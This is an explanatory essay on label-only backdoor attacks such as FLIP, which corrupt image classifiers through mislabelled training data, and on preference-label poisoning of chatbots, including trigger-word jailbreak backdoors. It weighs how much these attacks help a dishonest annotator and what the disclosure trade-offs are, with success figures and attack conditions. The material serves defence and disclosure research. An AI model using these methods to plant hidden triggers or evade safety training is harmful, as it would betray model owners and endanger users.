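# Publishing backdoor attacks that malicious data annotators could use: dual use and responsible disclosure

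## Training labels, backdoors and the decision to publish

A label-only backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model by changing only the labels in its training data. The model works normally until a particular signal appears in its input, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed that an attack named FLIP can plant such a backdoor by changing 2% of the labels in a standard image dataset.

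Model owners often get their training labels from outsiders, such as paid strangers or somebody else's model. Researchers who discover a backdoor attack that works through these labels therefore have knowledge that would help both dishonest labellers and defenders. This knowledge is "dual use", and the researchers have to decide what to do with it.

### How a classifier learns, and who supplies the labels

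An image classifier takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. Its developers train it on pairs, each consisting of an input (the picture) and a label (its class), instead of writing rules for telling trucks from deer. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the usual procedure. The network turns each picture into a list of probabilities, one per class, and a loss function measures how far that list is from the label. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, to make the total loss over all pairs as small as it can. Afterwards the developers check the result on pairs held back from training.

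Training does not check whether labels are correct. If a picture of a truck is labelled "deer", training adjusts the model's parameters towards predicting "deer" for that picture, just as it would for a correct label. One such error among tens of thousands of examples rarely matters because the correct examples outweigh it, but whoever supplies the labels still has some influence over the finished model.

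That supplier is the annotator, who may be a person or a program. For years the best-known source of human annotators was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Its workers labelled the more than 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a dataset used to develop much of computer vision. Anyone willing could join, and the workers were anonymous to the people who used their labels. Kauffman (2026), one of those workers, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the marketplace opened in late 2005, that more than 500,000 workers had once signed up, and that the tasks ranged from surveys to AI training and content moderation. Amazon scheduled it to close on 30 September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*.

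Specialised firms carry out annotation, and much of it is now for chatbots. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature, describes thousands of people at companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI who write the replies a helpful assistant would give and score the replies of existing models. A judgement of which of two answers is better is called a preference label, and it is used to train a chatbot just as the label "truck" is used to train a classifier. Mercor, another such firm, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform every week. One of them told the reporters that her managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client". The model's owner, in turn, may not know who the annotators are.

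Programs do some annotation, with or without the customer's knowledge. *Amazon припинить приймати нових клієнтів для Mechanical Turk* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on Mechanical Turk's decline, cites a 2023 analysis in which 33% to 46% of the marketplace's workers used large language models to do their tasks.

In distillation, developers deliberately use a program to label data. A developer who wants a small model that is cheap to run feeds images to a large existing model, the teacher, and trains the small one, the student, on the teacher's outputs. Those outputs are usually soft labels, which spread probability over several classes ("mostly truck, a little car") instead of naming one. If the developer downloads the teacher from a stranger, that stranger is in effect an annotator.

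### Backdoors and triggers

Gu and colleagues introduced the backdoor to this field in 2017. Their example was a street-sign classifier that performs well on ordinary signs but reports a speed limit whenever a stop sign carries a certain sticker. The sticker is the trigger, the signal that activates the backdoor. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one that classifies signs correctly and one that only detects the trigger and overrides the first. An attacker cannot add a second network to somebody else's model, so training has to fit both jobs into a single set of parameters.

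In Jha and colleagues' example, a backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures of trucks and deer correctly, but labels a truck as "deer" when the trigger is added to the picture. The conventional way to produce this behaviour is to add the trigger to some training pictures and label them all "deer", so that the model comes to treat the trigger as strong evidence for that class.

A backdoor attack requires someone to corrupt the training data and, later, someone to get the trigger into a picture that the deployed model will classify. An annotator who can do the first but has no way to arrange the second, alone or through an accomplice, gains nothing from the attack. Success rates are all measured with the trigger already in place, so they don't measure whether an attacker could get it there.

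### Two measures of an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test pictures with the trigger added that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

Researchers usually test these attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained a classifier on the correct labels and measured a clean accuracy of 92.57%. When they added the trigger to the 1,000 test pictures of trucks, this classifier labeled about one of them as a deer. The corresponding figure for dogs and cats was about 61 in 1,000, because classifiers sometimes confuse the two even when trained on correct labels. An attack success rate of 6% is therefore alarming for trucks and deer, but for dogs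 and cats it is no higher than the error rate without a backdoor.

Papers also differ in which triggered pictures they count, so attacks reported at 95% in two papers may not be equally strong. Dey and Islam count only pictures from the class under attack. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts pictures from every class except the one the attacker chose.

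An attacker wants both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. A trigger that works one time in five is a poor tool, and buyers check clean accuracy. In the setting of Gu and colleagues, a customer accepts a model only if its accuracy on held-back data reaches a target, so a backdoored model that falls short is rejected. They contrast their attack with an earlier one on collaborative training, in which an attacker who corrupted 10% of the data could get a chosen class misclassified 99% of the time. Any routine accuracy check would have revealed a problem.

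When an attacker controls only the labels, adding more wrong labels generally makes the trigger more reliable but the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Xu and colleagues explain that training and test pictures come from the same population, so any feature the relabelled pictures share will also appear in innocent test pictures, and the model may get those wrong too. Their own attack largely avoids this trade-off. On several datasets, it succeeds more than 90% of the time and lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

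### Ordinary errors, other poisoning, and altered images

Crowd-sourced labels contain many honest mistakes, because workers get tired or misread the instructions and some pictures are hard. This noise makes a model somewhat less accurate but gives nobody control over it. In a label-only backdoor, the attacker chooses which labels will be wrong, and the attack's effectiveness depends mostly on that choice. When Jha and colleagues relabelled randomly chosen trucks as deer, they needed roughly ten times as many wrong labels to plant a backdoor as FLIP did, and clean accuracy fell quickly. Each label FLIP changes still looks, on its own, like a careless worker's mistake. For this reason, Jha and colleagues think colluding annotators could hide among honest errors. How well they could hide must depend on how many honest errors the dataset has.

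Corrupting labels to harm a model is much older than FLIP. Data poisoning means corrupting training data to change how the trained model behaves, and most kinds do not use a trigger. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes two of these kinds in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An availability attack degrades the whole model until it is useless. Flipping labels can do this, but it may require changing a large share of the data, and ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals the damage. A targeted attack changes the model's answer on a few particular inputs. NIST considers this easy for anyone who controls the labels, because the model will learn a wrong label from examples that carry it. However, the attacker has to pick those inputs before training. A trigger removes that limit, because the attacker can add it to pictures that did not exist when the model was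 trained.

Most backdoor attacks before FLIP corrupted both the images and the labels, as Jha and colleagues point out, and a human checker would notice the wrong labels. Turner, Tsipras and Madry therefore altered the pictures so that their labels still looked right, in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019). In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), Barni, Kallas and Tondi tampered only with pictures that already belonged to the chosen class. Both are "clean-label" attacks. A "clean-image" attack is another name for a label-only backdoor, which leaves the pictures alone and changes the labels. Clean-label attacks suit an outsider who can slip pictures into a dataset that somebody else will label, while label-only attacks suit the person who does the labelling.

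### Why clean images looked safe

A model seems to need training pictures that contain a trigger to learn to connect that trigger with the class "deer". If so, an owner who took every picture personally, or checked that none had been altered, could feel secure whatever the labels said.

Experiments supported this view. Jha and colleagues used clean pictures to distill a teacher with a conventional backdoor into a student. The backdoor worked on 99.8% of triggered pictures in the teacher but only 0.2% in the student, probably because clean pictures never activate the teacher's backdoor, so almost none of the labels it passes on are corrupted. Several research groups had even recommended distillation as a way to remove backdoors.

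The assumption also appears in definitions. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a poisoned training set as one with triggered pictures inserted into it. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy describes the trigger as something the attacker adds to both training and test samples. FLIP would not count as a backdoor attack under either definition, although it had been public since 2023.

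This reasoning fails because a model's parameters depend on the combined effect of all its training pairs. Jha and colleagues chose wrong labels whose combined effect on training resembles that of a conventional backdoor, even though no picture contains the trigger. Xu and colleagues instead built the trigger from variation that the clean pictures already contain. Jha and colleagues mention two earlier label-only backdoors, which did little to change the general belief. One was limited to tasks where a picture carries several labels at once, and the other worked only if the attacker was free to design the trigger.

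### Disclosure, and four decisions

In coordinated disclosure, often called responsible disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw in a product such as a web browser reports it privately to the maker. The two agree on a delay, called an embargo, and the researcher publishes once the maker has released a fix or the embargo has ended. Public disclosure means publishing the flaw for everyone, with or without private notice beforehand. Coordinated disclosure assumes that the maker can repair the product, so it fits label-only backdoors badly. They exploit a weakness in supervised learning in general, which no single company can patch.

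A researcher in this position has four decisions to make, starting with whether to do the work at all. Jha and colleagues write that they designed a strong attack to encourage stronger defences, and wanted to correct a false sense of security among people who control their own images. However, a dishonest annotator could learn from the work which labels to change, which he might never have worked out himself.

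Researchers then have to choose whom to tell first. Labelling firms, maintainers of public datasets, people who share teacher models and companies that train on purchased labels all have some claim to early warning, and none of them can fix the problem for the others.

The third decision is what to publish. A paper can report that an attack exists and how strong it is, explain the method in full, or come with proof-of-concept code that carries out the attack. Xu and colleagues link to their code on the first page of their paper. Jha and colleagues released a set of corrupted labels, which Dey and Islam later used to test defences. An attacker could also use those labels to poison a model trained on the same pictures.

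Last, the researcher has to decide what remedy to offer alongside the attack. Jha and colleagues advised people who distil shared models to use safety measures such as SPECTRE, an existing method for filtering out poisoned training data. Three years later, Dey and Islam confirmed that SPECTRE stops the attack on trucks and deer. They also found that a defender who does not know how many labels are bad loses a fifth of the training data in every class by using it.

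## What the published attacks give a dishonest annotator

The danger of publishing an attack depends partly on uplift, which is how much the publication adds to what an attacker could already do. For FLIP, this means comparing a dishonest annotator who has read the paper by Jha and colleagues with one who has not. The paper's experiments provide most of the numbers for both.

### What was public before FLIP

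One of the two label-only backdoors that came before FLIP, by Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021), survived distillation, so anyone who knew that work had reason to doubt that distilling on clean pictures was safe.

In *Clean-image Backdoor* (2023), Chen, Lou and colleagues attacked multi-label models, which list everything in a picture. Their trigger is a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The attacker changes the annotations of the training pictures that contain this combination. When the combination appears in a new picture, the trained model misses an object that is there or reports one that isn't. The attack succeeded up to 98% of the time.

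An ordinary classifier gives each picture a single label, so there are no combinations of labels to exploit. Jha and colleagues point out that the multi-label attack then amounts to picking pictures of trucks at random and labelling them "deer". Anybody could think of that without reading a paper, so it is a fair measure of what an annotator could do before FLIP.

### How labels alone can carry a backdoor

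Each training picture shifts the model's parameters in a direction that depends partly on its label. In a conventional backdoor attack, the combined shifts from truck pictures that contain the trigger and are labelled "deer" create a backdoor.

FLIP gets close to the same result by changing only labels, without putting any triggered pictures in the owner's dataset. The attacker privately trains a conventionally backdoored model, then searches for label changes that would make clean pictures push the parameters in the same direction as the poisoned pictures did. A small share of those changes produces most of the effect, so the attacker keeps only that share and leaves every other label correct.

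Nobody could pick the pictures FLIP relabels by eye. Jha and colleagues tried the obvious guess of relabeling the trucks that most resemble the trigger. With 1,000 changed labels, this succeeded 17.9% of the time, hardly better than the 16.2% they got from trucks chosen at random. FLIP also relabels some pictures that aren't trucks. Dey and Islam found that, in one set of 1,500 changed labels, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 were changed to "deer", with the rest scattered over other classes.

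It is not fully clear why these particular pictures work. Jha and colleagues suspect that certain pictures are intrinsically related to the trigger, because the labels they computed for one model also worked on others.

### The uplift on CIFAR-10

The table gives Jha and colleagues' results for FLIP and for randomly chosen trucks. A model trained on the correct labels reached a clean accuracy of 92.4%.

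| Labels changed | FLIP: attack success | FLIP: clean accuracy | Random trucks: attack success | Random trucks: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 87.2% | 91.7% | 7.7% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 90.7% | 16.2% | 91.0% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 89.9% | 23.0% | 90.0% |
| 2,500 | – | – | 42.9% | 87.6% |
| 5,000 | – | – | 94.9% | 83.0% |

FLIP's advantage is that it needs to change few labels. With 1,000 labels changed, its attack success rate is 83 percentage points higher than that of random changes. Clean accuracy is almost the same in both cases, so a label changed by FLIP does about as much damage to ordinary performance as one changed at random.

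Random relabelling also appears to work with 5,000 changed labels, presumably because the model learns to call trucks deer whether or not the trigger is there. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training pictures of trucks, so changing 5,000 labels means labelling every truck a deer, which leaves the model no reason to answer "truck". Clean accuracy fell by 9.4 points, which fits this explanation because trucks make up a tenth of the test pictures. The smaller attacks follow the same pattern, with 16.2% success when a fifth of the trucks were relabelled and 42.9% when half were.

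Random relabelling therefore probably doesn't plant a backdoor in any useful sense. It teaches the model to confuse two classes, and an owner who checked the accuracy on trucks would notice. So the gap between the two methods looks larger than the tenfold difference in labels that Jha and colleagues report. FLIP was the first published way for an annotator to make an ordinary classifier respond to a trigger fixed in advance by changing labels alone, and changing 2% of them was enough.

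FLIP also lowers accuracy on the class it attacks. When Xu and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, but accuracy on the attacked class fell by as much as 13.3 points. An owner who checks only overall accuracy would probably miss this.

The attack can work with even fewer labels if the trigger is easier to learn. Changing 300 labels gave 54.9% success with the trigger used in the table and 95.3% with a more conspicuous one.

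Dey and Islam reproduced the main result. They trained their own models on the labels that Jha and colleagues had released and measured 99.7% success at 1,500 labels, against a published 99.8%. With the conspicuous trigger, they measured 32.4%, against a published 99.9%. They used a reduced version of that trigger, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that an attacker may need to copy the trigger quite faithfully when using it.

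### Cost and limits

Jha and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need just under one GPU-hour (an hour's use of a single graphics processor), with about ten minutes spent training the example model and forty computing the labels. Their headline results used fifty example models, which took more computation, but with only one, changing 1,000 labels still succeeded 98.0% of the time. A reader can use the paper's findings without repeating its full set of experiments, which took about 2,600 GPU-hours.

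The need for computing power will not stop many people, but the conditions under which the attack works are a more serious obstacle. The next table shows how often the attack succeeded with 1,500 changed labels in several of the settings that Jha and colleagues tried.

| Setting | Attack success with 1,500 changed labels |
|---|---|
| Main experiment (CIFAR-10) | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes | 95.2% |
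| Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset | 57.0% |
| A trigger that alters only a few pixels | 29.9% |
| A large pretrained vision transformer | 40.2% |
| Attacker knows 40% of the training data | 74.1% |
| Attacker knows 20% of the training data | 21.8% |
| For comparison: random trucks relabelled | 23.0% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack's success rate was 56.0% with 500 changed labels, and tripling that number raised it by only one percentage point. Jha and colleagues note that each Tiny-ImageNet class has only 500 training pictures, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, which may partly explain the small gain.

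The vision transformer experiment matters more for judging present danger because it used what Jha and colleagues call the more common way to build a classifier. They took a large model already trained on another dataset and trained only its last layer, using the corrupted labels. The backdoor worked on two in five truck images that contained the trigger. That rate is low compared with the main experiment's, but it might be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

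An annotator's success depends most on how much of the dataset they have seen. FLIP chooses which labels to change based on the whole dataset, so an annotator who has seen only part of it chooses worse. The attack is still dangerous when the annotator has seen 40% of the dataset, but at 20% it does no better than relabeling randomly chosen truck images. Its success rate is then 21.8%, compared with 23.0% for random choice, and with 1,000 changed labels the rates are 15.7% and 16.2%.

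Researchers disagree about how much the attacker needs to know about the model. Jha and colleagues found that labels computed for one architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers) usually carry over to another. In one test between two related networks, the success rate was 98.0% at 1,500 labels. But Xu and colleagues found that FLIP worked only when the owner's network resembled the attacker's example. Its success rate on a vision transformer was 3.4%.

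Part of the explanation may be that Xu and colleagues set FLIP a harder task. They wanted the trigger to work on pictures from every class except the target class, whereas Jha and colleagues mostly tested it on trucks alone. Xu and colleagues were also presenting a rival attack, so they had an interest in showing where FLIP fails. The safest reading is that FLIP transfers between similar networks and has poor to moderate success on very different ones.

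### Soft labels and distillation

An annotator who gives each picture a single label, such as "truck" or "deer", can only be right or wrong about it. A teacher model in distillation gives soft labels, which can assign slightly more probability to a wrong class across thousands of pictures. Jha and colleagues used this in softFLIP, a variant of FLIP that runs the same search but keeps the resulting soft labels instead of rounding them to single classes.

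With softFLIP's labels at full strength, the attack on the student succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for an ordinary poisoned teacher. The student's clean accuracy was 93.0%, about one point below that of a model trained on correct labels.

Jha and colleagues then diluted the corrupted labels by mixing them with the correct ones. When the correct labels made up 80% of the mixture, the backdoor still worked 86.1% of the time, but at 90% its success rate fell to 33.6%. In the 80% mixture, every label gives at least 80% of its probability to the correct class, so someone who checked only the most likely class for each training picture would find no mistakes.

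In the softFLIP experiments, Jha and colleagues fed the corrupted soft labels directly to the student. An attacker who answers labelling requests over the internet could do the same if he knew which pictures were coming. An attacker who shares a teacher model as a file has a harder job, because the model itself would have to produce those labels when someone else runs it on their own pictures. The experiments didn't test that step, so they don't establish how well it would work.

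The softFLIP results also add less to public knowledge than the results for ordinary labels. Ge and colleagues had already shown that distillation does not reliably remove backdoors. softFLIP further shows that the attacker can start from a trigger fixed in advance instead of designing one for the purpose.

### What Jha and colleagues released, and why

Jha, Hayase and Oh's code repository, *FLIP* (2023), contains a cleaned-up implementation of the whole attack, from training the example model to measuring success on a victim model. It also provides the finished labels used for the paper's main results, "for analysis", and says a fuller version of the code is available to anyone who asks.

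The finished labels are of little direct use to a dishonest annotator. They belong to three public research datasets whose correct labels anyone can download, and no company is likely to pay strangers to label those pictures again. The code is more useful, because a programmer could adapt it to a private dataset. But the paper describes the procedure in enough detail for a programmer to recreate the code, so having the code probably saves an attacker time more than it gives him a new ability.

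Jha and colleagues hoped to spur defences, and on their last conference slide they urged practitioners to be cautious with model weights found online and with crowd-sourced labels. They also encouraged further work on attacks. SPECTRE had stopped FLIP in their tests, and they called finding attacks that get past it "a rewarding future research direction".

That invitation is normal in this field, where researchers trust a defence after it has survived attempts to break it. But it also means that the paper's contribution to attackers would extend beyond FLIP. The main text of both the preprint and the conference version goes straight from the conclusion to the acknowledgments, with no section on ethics or broader impact. Jha and colleagues estimate what the attack would cost an adversary, but they do not weigh that against the benefits of releasing it.

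### The attacks that followed

Label-only backdoors would probably have become known before long even if Jha and colleagues had not published FLIP. Rong, Shen and colleagues presented a different one in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). They seem to have reached the idea on their own, because they described their attack as the first of its kind for general image classification even though FLIP had appeared the year before.

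One published attack looks for a feature that some of the clean pictures already have. In the paper's example, if every training picture taken on a cloudy day has the same wrong label, the model may learn to connect clouds with that label. The attacker then uses pictures that happen to have the feature, or slightly alters others to add it. In the actual attack, the feature is a numerical pattern too faint for people to notice.

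Rong and colleagues' attack is much weaker than FLIP. They changed 2,500 of CIFAR-10's labels, or 5%. Altered pictures then triggered the backdoor 48.2% of the time on one network and 39.1% on another. Pictures that naturally had the feature triggered it 89.9% and 62.7% of the time, but an attacker can't choose which pictures those are. If FLIP had remained secret, the idea of a label-only backdoor would still have been public by 2024, though perhaps not a version that worked nearly every time.

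FLIP more directly influenced the 2025 attack by Xu and colleagues, who ran its released code as a baseline and designed their attack to overcome its weaknesses. Like Rong and colleagues, they take the trigger from the clean pictures, but they train a generative network to find it, which takes at most two hours on one high-end processor. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time after they relabelled one in every thousand pictures outside the chosen class. This required about 45 labels, whereas FLIP needs several hundred.

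In exchange, the attacker gives up some control over the trigger. FLIP starts from a trigger the attacker has already chosen, whereas Xu and colleagues have to use whatever their network finds, which is mostly a change in colour. The same network must then process each picture before the victim's model receives it, and in the experiments the network was also given the picture's true class. An attacker who submits image files to an online service could do this, but not one who hopes to put a sticker on a truck.

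The later attack is much more useful to a single annotator than FLIP. With individual annotators in mind, Xu and colleagues tested both attacks when the attacker can see only a tenth of the training data. FLIP succeeded 20.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on CIFAR-100. Their own attack succeeded 90.3% and 68.2% of the time, and it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.15 points. Such an annotator would have learned little of practical use from the 2023 paper, but he could learn a working attack from the 2025 paper, as long as he can also get his altered pictures to the finished model.

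## How exposed crowdsourcing and distillation are to such an attack

In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker's labels go straight into the training set. A real annotator has less control, because a platform decides which pictures each worker sees, other workers may label the same pictures, and the model's owner may combine their answers before training. The owner's exposure depends on how many labels one party can control and how much that party knows about the rest of the data. Both vary a great deal between crowdsourced class labels, preference labels for chatbots, and labels from someone else's model.

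### Crowdsourced class labels

Jha and colleagues warn about colluding workers, but their experiments don't simulate a crowd. One attacker chooses the label changes, and all of them end up in the training data. Dey and Islam's reproduction uses the same setup, with an attacker who knows the training pictures and changes 1,500 labels directly.

A common precaution is to give each picture to several workers and keep the majority answer. Suppose an owner has 50,000 pictures, as in CIFAR-10, and sends each one to three randomly chosen workers. A fraction *f* of the workers collude. They have a list of 1,000 pictures and the wrong label to give each one.

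A picture gets the wrong label if at least two of its three workers belong to the group. If f is the fraction of workers who collude, the chance that exactly two of the three belong is 3f²(1 − f) and the chance that all three do is f³, for a total of 3f² − 2f³. If 10% of workers collude, that is 0.03 − 0.002, or 2.8%, so the group mislabels about 28 of its 1,000 pictures. With only one label per picture, it would have mislabeled 100.

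| Share of workers who collude | Listed pictures won with one label each | Listed pictures won with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 28 |
| 20% | 200 | 104 |
| 30% | 300 | 216 |
| 40% | 400 | 352 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |

FLIP succeeded only 12% of the time with 150 well-chosen labels, so 28 would probably achieve almost nothing. With 300 labels, it succeeded about half the time. To outvote the other annotators on that many of its listed pictures, the group would need about 36% of the workforce, and above 50%, voting would help the group.

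Including pictures outside its list, the group has a majority on about 1,400 pictures and so controls their labels. It would control 5,000 if each picture got only one label. Most of the 1,400 are no use for FLIP, which depends on changing the labels of particular pictures. The group could make its list longer, but because it wins a majority on only 2.8% of pictures, it would have to list about 35,700 to win 1,000. Each member would then answer wrongly in 71% of their tasks, instead of 2% with the short list, and would appear to be very bad at the job.

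Failed attempts also leave a record. With the short list, about 243 of the listed pictures each get a vote from only one member of the group, who is outvoted two to one. An owner who keeps the individual votes can look for workers who are often outvoted. This check isn't possible with one label per picture, because there is no second answer to compare.

### What the voting example leaves out

The calculation treats *f* as a share of the workers, but the result depends on the malicious workers' share of the votes. The two can differ because one person may have several accounts and some workers do far more tasks than others.

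Much of the protection that voting gives also depends on assigning tasks at random. If workers could choose their own tasks, the group would need only two votes on each listed picture to win all 1,000, which is 2,000 of the 150,000 votes, or 1.3% of the job. On platforms that let workers browse for tasks, voting may therefore give much less protection than the table shows.

Honest mistakes also help the attacker. Suppose 10% of workers collude and each honest worker has a 5% chance of mistakenly picking the wrong label the group wants. Each vote then has a 14.5% chance (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) of being for that label. Putting 14.5% into the same formula gives 5.7%, so the group gets its label on 57 pictures, twice as many as without the mistakes. A 5% error rate is more plausible for dogs and cats than for trucks and deer, since few people confuse a truck with a deer.

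A more serious problem is that workers may not be independent even if they don't collude. Сизов reports that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models. If they all used the same model to label pictures and somebody had tampered with it, that person would control the same share of the votes. By the formula, he would decide the labels of 25% to 44% of the pictures he targeted. This is a worst case, because the figure doesn't measure whether the workers used the same model. But an owner who pays three people to label a picture may get three labels from one model.

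Voting also does not protect against people who handle the labels after the vote. An employee of a labelling firm who can edit the finished file controls every label in it, and may also have all the images. For FLIP, one such insider is a more plausible attacker than a large group of strangers working together.

Neither Jha and colleagues nor Dey and Islam tested FLIP against a vote. In the closest experiment, the attacker had seen only part of the dataset. FLIP was no better than random relabelling when the attacker had seen 20% of the pictures, but at 80% it succeeded 96.6% of the time with 1,000 changed labels. In the voting example, a group with 10% of the workers would see about 27% of the pictures, because each picture goes to three people, but it could change only 2.8% of the labels. FLIP looks impractical for a group that small, even if the group knows every picture in advance.

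The 2025 attack by Xu and colleagues is harder to dismiss. It still worked well on CIFAR-10 when the attacker saw only a tenth of the data, roughly what a group would see if it supplied a tenth of the labels and those labels weren't put to a vote. The attack can work with about 45 labels. A group that outvotes honest workers on 1,400 pictures has far more than that, but it would have to find out which pictures it controls before deciding how to label them. Colluding workers might do this by comparing their tasks, if they had time before submitting.

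### Preference labels

A preference label is harder to check than a class label, because two honest people may disagree about which answer is better. It also passes through more stages before it affects the finished model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the usual assumption is that an annotator prefers A with probability

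1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred, and A becomes more likely to be preferred as its score rises above B's. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels, so a false label pushes the two scores towards the wrong order. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. At this stage the reward model's scores replace human judgments, so any bias it has learned affects answers that no human has compared. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

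An annotator's control over these labels depends on the dataset. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) used a public Anthropic dataset in which a single annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers. No other annotators voted on the ranking, so a worker who did 5% of the job controlled 5% of the labels.

Rando and Tramèr gave their attacker that position. He writes prompts that ask for something harmful, adds a secret word to them and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The aim is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests unless the word is present. This attack requires more control than a label-only backdoor, because the annotator also writes part of the input, but many chatbot annotators have that control.

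Corrupting the reward model was easy. When the attacker supplied 0.5% of the comparisons, a little over 200, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the harmful answer fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger word was present, which is worse than guessing. Getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot took about ten times as much mislabelled data. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, and the developer had to reuse the attacker's prompts in the last stage of training. Rando and Tramèr explain that the attacker can't choose or rate what the chatbot writes in that stage, so he loses much of his influence. Less mislabelled data was enough if training went on for longer or if the attacker targeted only one harmful topic.

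If twenty annotators shared the work equally, one of them could supply that 5% alone. With hundreds of annotators, reaching 5% would take several annotators working together or one person with many accounts.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) thought this gave the annotator too much freedom, because annotators usually only rank answers. They also argued that a strange word in many prompts is easy to spot. Their attack, RankPoison, changes only the rankings. It is meant to make a chatbot write longer answers, which would cost customers money because many services charge by length. After they flipped 5% of the labels, the chatbot's answers were longer than a clean model's on 73% of test prompts.

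They also made a version that acts mainly on questions that begin with a particular common word. Answers to such questions were longer 70% of the time, compared with 54% for other questions. This is a label-only backdoor in the strict sense, though not a very selective one. The attacker also doesn't need to get the trigger to the finished model, since ordinary users type the word anyway.

But RankPoison needs access that a worker wouldn't have, because it uses a reward model trained on correct labels to search the whole dataset for the best labels to flip. Wang and colleagues also tried flipping labels at random among comparisons where the shorter answer had won, which is closer to what a worker could do with their own share of the tasks. Answers were longer on 57% of prompts, and the proportion of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% under RankPoison. A realistic attacker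 would therefore lengthen answers less effectively than RankPoison does and cause more harmful answers, which a safety test might reveal.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who adds new comparisons to a public dataset and so controls the text as well as the labels. This attacker is more like a dishonest data publisher than an annotator. The goal was to make a chatbot mention a chosen company or group in a flattering or hostile way. Adding poisoned comparisons equal to 1% to 5% of the original data made reward models prefer such answers to the original good ones in 80% to 95% of cases, on average.

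One of the attacked datasets takes its preferences from Reddit users' votes rather than from paid annotators, so anyone with a Reddit account could have supplied a small part of the labels.

### How few preference labels could be enough

The 5% figure comes from particular attacks, and a cleverer attacker might need less. Research since 2025 has tried to find the minimum. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, assume an annotator who can only flip preference labels, which they consider the most realistic threat.

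In their argument, a reward model turns each answer into a fixed number of features, *n*, and computes the score from them. The dataset contains *N* comparisons, usually far more than *n*. If the features stay fixed during training, changes to the labels affect the result only through *n* totals, one for each feature. Many sets of changes produce the same totals, so an attacker who has found one set that works can look for a smaller set with the same effect.

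A large dataset may protect its owner less than the owner expects, because more comparisons dilute each false label but also give the attacker more combinations to choose from. Kusaka and colleagues found that the savings were largest when *N* was large relative to *n*. Their theory makes the attack easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the attacker has the whole labelled dataset and can adjust the probability of a label smoothly instead of changing it from one answer to the other.

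An attacker must also flip some minimum number of labels to succeed. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) derives a lower bound on that number for DPO in a simplified kind of language model. It shows that flipping one label shifts the training gradient, which determines how the parameters change, by a fixed amount of at most 2β, where β is a training setting. An attacker who needs a total shift of size G to produce the behaviour he wants must therefore flip at least G/(2β) labels.

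The real number may be much higher, because the flips available in a dataset may not add up in the right direction. For some targets no set of flips works, and finding out whether one exists is computationally hard in general. Like Kusaka and colleagues, Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can choose from the whole dataset, so their result gives a minimum for a well-informed insider. A worker who sees only his own comparisons would have fewer flips to choose from.

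An owner would still need to estimate how many labels might be false. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a training method that tolerates a limited number of flipped labels, but the owner has to supply the limit. An owner who doesn't know how many annotators are working together can only guess the limit.

An attacker may not need a job as an annotator. Many chatbot services let users rate answers with a thumb up or down, and some companies train later versions on those ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what one ordinary user could do with prompts and ratings alone. The user prompts the chatbot so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then gives those answers a thumb up. The paper reports that hundreds of such interactions could teach a model invented facts, false financial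 news or insecure programming habits, and that the effects carried over to other contexts.

Their main tests used models with 7 billion parameters and 2,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. They first put false examples directly into the training data to see how much preference training could change. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions. That figure is an upper bound for somebody with access to the data, not an ordinary user's success rate.

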